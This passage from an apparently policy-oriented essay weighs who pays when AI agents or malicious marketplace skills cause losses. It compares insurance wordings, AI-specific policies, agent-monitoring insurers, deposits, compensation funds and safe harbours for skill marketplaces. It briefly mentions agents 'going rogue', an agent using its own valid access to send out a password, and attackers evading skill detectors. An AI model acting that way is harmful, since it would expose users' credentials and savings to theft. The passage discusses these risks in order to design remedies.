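These exclusions probably make little difference to Rosa, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and physical damage and would rarely have paid for stolen savings. Larkfield's professional or cyber policy is more relevant, but its wording may not make clear whether it covers her loss. Rosanes reported in September, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026), that wording that doesn't mention AI could lead to disputed claims under both kinds of policy. Cyber insurers are adapting their policies because agents raise new questions about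 what counts as a hack, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). One difficult case is an agent that uses its own valid access to send out a password.

Some insurers have begun to sell explicit cover for AI. CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small firms' AI agents. According to Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, the policy addresses cases outside standard cyber and general policies. It could suit Larkfield, depending on the price and the exclusions.

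The startup Harbor plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that monitors agents could charge careful customers less, as AIUC hopes to do through its tests, but it would also see much of each customer's business.

### Deposits, funds and safe harbours

A publisher's deposit gives victims something to collect, but in the worked example the deposit would have to be $1 million before the risk of losing it justified a $20,000 check. Shavell objects that minimum-asset rules shut out people who could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. *The Agent Economy (2026)* suggests starting with full liability for an agent's creator or operator, then moving gradually towards insurance and deposits in cryptocurrency. The paper raises the concern that liable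 owners would keep their agents under tight control, but this is a benefit when an agent has access to bank accounts.

A compensation fund can pay even when nobody finds the thief. New Jersey, for example, set up a fund, with contributions from car insurers, for people hurt by drivers who couldn't pay. A fund for skills could collect a cent per installation from agent companies and large marketplaces. On the nearly 280 million installations Anthropic reported in October, that would have raised about $2.8 million, enough to refund about 310 people who had each lost $9,000. One bad update that cost 10,000 people $9,000 each would require $90 million, so the fund would have to limit its payments or buy insurance of its own. It should also charge careless companies more, or they would have little reason to improve.

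A safe harbour protects a marketplace from liability if it carries out a fixed list of duties. In the worked example, the marketplace could spend $20,000 on the check to avoid an expected bill of $60,000. If the component still caused harm, the marketplace would owe nothing. Small operators would know in advance what the law requires, which should ease the fear of closure. Victims would still face the remaining 1% risk, so a safe harbour works best alongside a fund.

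The list has to be good, because marketplaces would have little legal reason to do more than it required. It should also protect honest authors from excessive removals. *Delegation Rights* would make platforms responsible for arbitrarily excluding certified agents and for failing to record their reasons. Marketplaces could have a similar duty to explain each removal and hear appeals. Lawmakers shouldn't require a particular detector, since attackers would learn to evade it. They could instead require marketplaces to test their detectors regularly on recent attacks and publish how many attacks the detectors missed and how many harmless skills they flagged.
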